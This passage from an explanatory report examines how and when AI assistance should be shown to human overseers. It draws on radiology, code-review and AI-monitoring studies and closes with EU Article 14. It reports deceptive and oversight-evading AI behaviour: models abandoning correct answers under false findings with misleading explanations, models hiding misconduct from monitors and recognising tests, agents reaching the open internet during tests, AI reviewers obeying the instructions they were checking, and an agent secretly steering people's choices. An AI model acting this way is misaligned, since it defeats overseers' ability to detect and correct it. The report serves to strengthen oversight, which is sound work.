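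*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended the fact-checking work to reading long texts, answering expert questions and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items, while a majority vote of online workers was right on 49.9%. Sending the AI's least confident items to people raised accuracy only to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to confirm that difference.

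Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the items where the AI was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI's answer was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point rise could be due to chance. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

Breaking a task into smaller questions can leave out the question that the check is meant to answer. Xu and colleagues had the AI break down conversations in which a model might be deceiving someone. It produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the model was being deceptive. This kind of help did not improve people's accuracy on the deception tasks.

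*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found more harm. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and possible deception. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78% of items. Pairing a person with a model also provided more independent information than pairing Sonnet with Gemini, whose errors overlapped more.

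AI help removed much of that advantage. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% when they worked alone to 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. With Gemini, which split the tasks into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People with help therefore made about 40% to 44% fewer corrections than they would have alone. This is close to the loss in the study by Taib and colleagues, where readers lost 45% of unmarked cancers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on items the AI got right.

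People with help also missed more of the unsafe plans in one set. Those working alone missed about 10%, while those with the two kinds of help missed 19% and 15%.

The researchers did not assign people to these conditions at random, and they warn against reading the differences as effects of the help. For two sets of factual questions, the assistants had no web search, while the comparison models did. The assistants' weaker advice may explain some of the lost corrections.

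Shi and colleagues tried to prevent deference by showing the candidate answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. But when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of possible lies and 16% of the time in a set of conversations that tested emotional understanding. Perhaps the AI gave more convincing reasons for its top answer.

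### Does it matter when the critique appears?

None of these experiments varied when people saw the AI's help. A direct test would give one group an AI critique before their first judgment and another group the same critique afterwards. No such experiment on overseers of AI models seems to have appeared by late 2026. Shi and colleagues include asking for a human judgment first among the approaches researchers should test.

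The closest experiment used ordinary programs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT, or a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from nothing. If the AI and the developers had missed faults independently, and the developers had searched as carefully as usual, together they would have found about 71%. Either the developers searched less once they had the AI's list, or the AI mostly found faults that they would have found anyway.

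Tufano and colleagues favour the first explanation. On average, developers given ChatGPT's review kept 7.1 of its 8.8 comments and added about 4.7 issues of their own, whereas developers without it reported 7.7 issues. The comments from developers with the review also clustered around the lines ChatGPT had mentioned. But some of the 7.7 issues would have been on ChatGPT's list, so these counts don't prove that developers with the review searched less. Starting from a review saved no time, even when the review was complete, because developers still had to understand and check each comment.

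The researchers suggest, but did not test, showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own, which is the second-read order. A developer who expects the AI's review might search less carefully, as some radiologists seem to when they expect marks.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small example from academic peer review. Four people rated a conference paper on the basis of the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but we would expect closer agreement if they all relied on the same source. Counting their ratings as four independent opinions would overstate the evidence. The AI rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it.

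### Help on request

More studies let people choose whether to see the help, but few measure whether their judgments improve. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed an AI review immediately and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the immediate review, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The veterinary radiologists described earlier also preferred immediate output, though they were not much more accurate with it.

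Hiding optional material can save time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment from late 2024 in which showing reviewers AI-written corrections by default made reviews take 5.5% longer, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the corrections so that reviewers had to click to see them.

People may also pay more attention to advice they have asked for. For one tool in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, programmers acted on 12.8% of the comments they requested and 6.8% of those that appeared automatically. But they may have requested comments mainly on code they already meant to improve.

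Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, measured reliance in a simpler task. Online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with a recommendation from an AI and, in some groups, a second opinion. Workers with a second opinion were in a similar position to an overseer who can consult a second model about the first one's answer. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Telling people that the second opinion came from a person rather than another AI made no difference.

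In a further experiment with 336 people, workers could request the second opinion. Lu and colleagues compared those who did so at least once with similar people who had no second opinions. Those who requested one followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who request a second opinion may still be more careful in ways that the comparison did not account for.

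Researchers who test the timing of AI assistance should be wary of using AI to score the results. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) gave teams doing creative work access to AI at different stages. Human scores for the quality of their proposals differed by 0.59 standard deviations between early and late access, but scores from ten language models hardly differed. Both sets of scores showed that AI access helped.

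### AI reviewers that give up correct answers

An AI that helps with oversight may also see someone else's opinion before it answers. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested how four Claude models respond when that opinion is wrong. In August 2026 they gave each model 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. The model first answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

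| Model | Correct from the image alone | Gave up a correct answer after the tool's false finding | Gave up a correct answer after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 almost always resisted the tool, but it wasn't good at telling true findings from false ones. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it was mostly ignoring the tool. Sonnet 5 looks more resistant than it was, because in seven of its 15 cases it never called the tool and so never saw the false finding.

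The radiologist's supposed opinion may have had the larger effect because the models trust people more than tools. But it was also part of the user's message, and a model might defer to anything the user tells it. Roy and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They had also planned to test 251 cases but stopped at 20. Still, the strongest model they tested had ten reversals in 13 cases, which is a high rate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) similarly found that language models took up doctors' suggestions whether these were good or bad.

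Because of this deference, if a model sees the overseer's verdict before giving its own, its agreement may do little more than repeat that verdict. Telling Haiku 4.5 to check the tool's findings against the image reduced its reversals from 15 to 9 of 18, but the reduction was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several models.

The models' explanations almost never mentioned a conflict between the image and the false finding, and usually cited the image as the reason for the new, wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described the normal curve of both halves of the diaphragm, but after reading the radiologist's supposed opinion, it reported that the curve was gone.

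## Which lessons carry over to the oversight of AI models

No experiment has directly tested when to show AI help to people overseeing AI models, so the best evidence still comes from radiology. How much of it applies depends on how closely overseeing AI models resembles reading scans.

### What the two jobs share

AI companies run large numbers of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's messages and actions, and other AI models, called *monitors*, read the transcripts for signs of misconduct. Almost every transcript is harmless, just as almost every screening mammogram is normal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, but that this amounts to about 100,000 flags a week. People review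 about 50 of them, after AI models have filtered and summarised the rest.

The problem may also be a small part of the material. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a tool that separates noticing a possible problem from judging it, because one harmful sentence is easy to overlook in an otherwise reasonable reply.

Overseers miss things in much the same ways as radiologists do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents on tasks with a hidden defect, such as a mistake in the logic for refunds. In 23 of 71 attempts, they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In other attempts, they saw evidence of the defect but did not fix it. The share of defects they resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, apparently because they aimed their checks better rather than checking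 more often. Highlighting the right line could help people aim their checks, but it would help less when they see the evidence and misjudge it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Radiologists can learn about many of their mistakes from biopsies and later screenings, but an AI agent's misconduct may never be discovered. Companies can search old transcripts, but only for kinds of misconduct they have thought of. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one such search found four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet.

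When the correct answers are unknown, developers often measure one AI against another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge whether its own conversations with users were potentially harmful. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged. If the classifier finds only 80 of every 100 harmful conversations and Claude finds none of the other 20, Claude's true detection rate would be about 62%.

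The assistant may also share the blind spots of the model it is checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a set of false statements. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each model wrongly accepts 20% of cases, both do so in 4% of cases when their errors are unrelated and in 9.8% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Choosing the two models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 in one test. In this example, that would reduce the 9.8% only to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates while ρ stayed at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2%. The measured improvement was smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and there was none with another method of reading the models' internal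 activity. A checker's accuracy seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

The most accurate models may be the least independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. By one measure, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models increased the amount of independent evidence, but a majority vote of the three strong models was right more often (93.3%) than a vote of the larger mixed group (91.5%).

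Unlike tumours, which do not adapt to detection software, AI models may adapt to their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models are getting better at hiding misconduct and at recognising tests. A model that could predict which passages a monitor examines could put a problem in the other passages. The material under review can also influence the reviewer. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), AI reviewers checked files of instructions for coding agents. They found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised, and in several cases they followed the instructions they were supposed to be checking.

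Experienced radiologists can reject most false marks, but an overseer may be unable to judge a critique of work far beyond their own ability. The AI monitor may also be unable to judge such work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that companies need cheap monitors to cover the large volume of AI activity, and that these will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee.

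Timing also matters in a second way for agents, because they may act before anyone reviews them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must assess agents while they are running, since some actions are irreversible and checking the final output does not reliably catch errors. A radiologist takes a second look before the woman gets her result, whereas reviewing an agent's finished transcript can lead to a repair but can't stop the action.

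The findings about people probably carry over better than the findings about software. Anchoring, searching less and taking the absence of a mark as reassurance all come from how people handle advice. With AI help, the overseers described earlier missed corrections they would otherwise have made, much as breast-screening readers missed cancers the software had not marked. But the balance of gains and losses depends on what the aid misses, and radiology studies cannot show what an AI monitor will miss.

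### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts in a week, 20 of them harmful, and its staff can read 500. If they choose 500 at random, they will read one harmful transcript on average. Now suppose an AI monitor flags 400 transcripts, including 16 of the harmful ones. Staff who read all 400 could catch up to 16 harmful transcripts and still have time to audit 100 of the transcripts the monitor didn't flag.

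The audit will almost never find the remaining four. They are scattered among 9,600 transcripts, so a random 100 contains 0.04 of them on average, or about one every 24 weeks. An audit that finds nothing is not very reassuring, because it is compatible with harm in up to 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 280.

Staff could draw the audit from transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold. If two of the four missed cases are among the 400 transcripts closest to the threshold, 100 of those transcripts will contain 0.5 missed cases on average, 12 times as many as a random audit. This would not help find misconduct to which the monitor gave very low scores.

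The company therefore has to measure the monitor's miss rate with planted cases. It could write 100 harmful transcripts, mix them with real ones and count how many of the 100 the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 80, its detection rate for cases of this kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The company also has to measure how often staff recognise the planted cases that the monitor flags. If they recognise three-quarters of those 80, the whole process catches 60% of the planted cases.

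Companies already plant test transcripts to check their monitoring of AI agents, but *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds their public reports insufficient. Anthropic reports how many planted transcripts its monitors flag but not how many reach a person, which may be fewer because a later filter can discard a flag. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted transcripts that reach a human reviewer and the share that reviewers then escalate.

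A detection rate for planted cases is informative only to the extent that those cases resemble real ones. A monitor might catch 80% of the misconduct that staff can imagine but far less of what a capable model would do to avoid notice. Random audits are still worthwhile because they occasionally reveal a kind of problem that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists both approaches, with tests on simulated attacks and past incidents alongside audits of current activity.

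### Five ways to arrange the review

Each display order has a counterpart in AI oversight. The judgments here about the merits of these counterparts are inferences from radiology and the few experiments on overseers.

In the second-read order, or *verdict before critique*, the overseer reads the work, records a decision with reasons, and only then sees a second AI's critique. The case for this order is strongest for a few consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, because the second AI cannot have influenced the first verdict. The agent under review can still influence it by recommending its own plan. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The main weakness of this order is that people seldom revise a first answer, so good critiques would often be wasted unless someone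 else settled the disagreements.

*Highlights during review*, the concurrent order, would suit long transcripts best. Marks halved reading time for stacks of breast images but saved little on ordinary mammograms, and a transcript of several hundred steps is more like a stack. The danger is that reviewers will miss problems in unmarked steps, especially if the agent can predict which steps will be marked. Highlights that point to evidence without giving a verdict may be safer, as selected quotations were for fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment.

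People can read only a tiny share of millions of transcripts, so some form of *AI sorting with audits* is unavoidable. In the example above, the AI-first order found 16 times as many harmful transcripts as random reading, but it still left four harmful ones unread. A company could at least prevent the sorting from biasing how staff read the transcripts they are given. In the simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI passed both suspicious and uncertain mammograms to the radiologist without indicating which were which. The company could likewise mix its 400 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts and remove the labels. Staff would then read the audit sample as carefully as the rest, but they would have to work without highlights.

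*Independent verdicts with arbitration* keep the overseer and the AI from influencing each other, and their disagreements show which cases need a closer look. But harmful work that both approve goes through without warning. If each approves 4 of the 20 harmful transcripts, both approve an average of 0.8 when their errors are unrelated, but 2.4 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The arbiters may also discount the AI's verdicts, as the Swedish consensus panel seems to have done. Since an overseer must read every case, this procedure can cover only a small part of an AI company's traffic.

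An *alert after approval* interrupts the overseer only when they have approved something that the AI rated highly suspicious. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, 3,959 examinations met the threshold for an alert, but radiologists saw an alert for only 56% of them, presumably because they had already found most of the others suspicious. They spent a median of 99 seconds on an examination that met the threshold, about three times as long as on an unlabelled one, which is manageable when alerts are rare. This design is attractive for AI oversight because an alert can only add scrutiny. A faulty or dishonest assistant could waste the overseer's time, but it could not persuade them to drop a concern. It could still fail to raise an alert, and overseers who rely on alerts may read less carefully. The alert also has to arrive before the approval takes effect, so it suits code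 awaiting deployment better than an agent that has already finished its task.

### When the AI is the better judge

Requiring overseers to give a verdict before seeing the AI's becomes harder to defend as AI gets better. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and an overseer is right in 70%, regardless of whether the AI is right. An overseer who answers first might follow the AI in 10% of their disagreements, while one who sees the AI's verdict from the start might follow it in 60%. These rates are invented, but the earlier experiments make a large gap between the two overseers plausible.

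| | Correct, of 1,000 | AI mistakes the overseer avoids, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer answers first | 725 | 31.5 |
| Overseer sees the AI's verdict first | 850 | 14 |
| AI alone | 950 | 0 |

If the goal is total accuracy, the AI should decide alone, because the human verdict takes effort and adds nothing. A first verdict from someone who does not understand the work is also close to a guess, and it takes time they could have spent examining evidence.

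Overseers should be judged by how many of the AI's mistakes they correct, not by their total accuracy. A company that trusted the AI on all 1,000 cases would not need an overseer. The AI gets 50 of those cases wrong, and having overseers answer before they see its answer preserves more than twice as many of the corrections. This matters most if the mistakes are not random, because a model that deceives its overseers will be wrong where errors do the most damage. These initial answers also let a company measure how well people judge without help, which it cannot do if they always see the AI's answer before giving their own.

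This reply depends on the overseer being right about a fair share of the AI's mistakes, and 70% is a generous assumption. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right on only 37% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. The first verdict also does not have to be the final decision. In the example, the AI is wrong in 35 of the 320 cases where it and the overseer initially disagree, or about one in nine. A second person would have to examine all 320 to find those 35, which is feasible for decisions about releasing a model but not for everyday code. For everyday work, a company could require first verdicts on a random sample, which would still measure how people and the AI perform separately.

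If the work is too difficult for anyone to judge unaided, it hardly matters whether the person or the AI gives a verdict first. The AI then has to supply evidence that a person can check, such as a test that the faulty code fails.

### A reader study for oversight aids

To find out which procedure works, a company could borrow the test that FDA recommends for reading aids. Suppose 24 overseers each judge the same 160 transcripts three times: without AI, with an AI critique from the start, and with the critique after a first verdict. The sessions are at least four weeks apart, and the order of the conditions varies between overseers. At ten minutes per transcript, each overseer would spend 80 hours judging. To discourage careless first verdicts, the researchers could withhold the critique at random in the third condition.

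Half of the transcripts would contain a planted problem, and the AI would have missed 40 of these 80 problems. Some of the clean transcripts should carry false flags. This mix is chosen according to how the AI performed, which FDA advises against, so the researchers would have to report results for flagged and missed problems separately. With the invented variances from the earlier reader-study example, 40 missed problems would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With only 12 missed problems, the margin would be about 12 points, too wide to measure the harm usefully.

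The company can then combine the two results using the monitor's real miss rate. Suppose that seeing the critique first raises detection by 20 percentage points for problems the monitor flags and lowers it by 16 for those it misses. If the monitor misses 20% of problems, the net gain is about 13 points. If it misses more than 56%, showing the critique first lowers detection overall. It could therefore make sense to show the critique when checking for ordinary coding mistakes but hide it when checking for deliberate concealment, if the monitor misses much more of the latter.

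Before the study, the researchers should choose their main measure and decide what counts as a correct description of a problem. The measure could be the share of planted problems that overseers both report and locate correctly, together with the rate of false alarms. Whoever scores the answers should not know which condition each answer came from. Overseers' own impressions would be a poor substitute for this scoring. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

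A test set with so many problem cases may make overseers unusually suspicious. A company could check for this by planting a few such cases in the ordinary queue, which a screening programme could hardly do with invented patients. For major decisions, Pistillo and colleagues similarly suggest measuring the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people reject.

### What European law requires

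Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Companies must also provide the system to users in a form that helps overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

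The article does not specify when overseers should see that output. Awareness alone seems to offer little protection, because the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment followed wrong verdicts despite repeated on-screen warnings. A company could do more by testing different display orders and building in the one that best enables people to correct the system.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This resembles double reading, but both people start from the AI's proposed match, so the second check adds little if that match misleads them in the same way.

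High-risk status depends largely on what a system is for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, so the article probably does not cover most of the agents that write code inside AI companies. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, which would include much radiology software, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how companies can comply. Those standards could still address when people see an AI's output.
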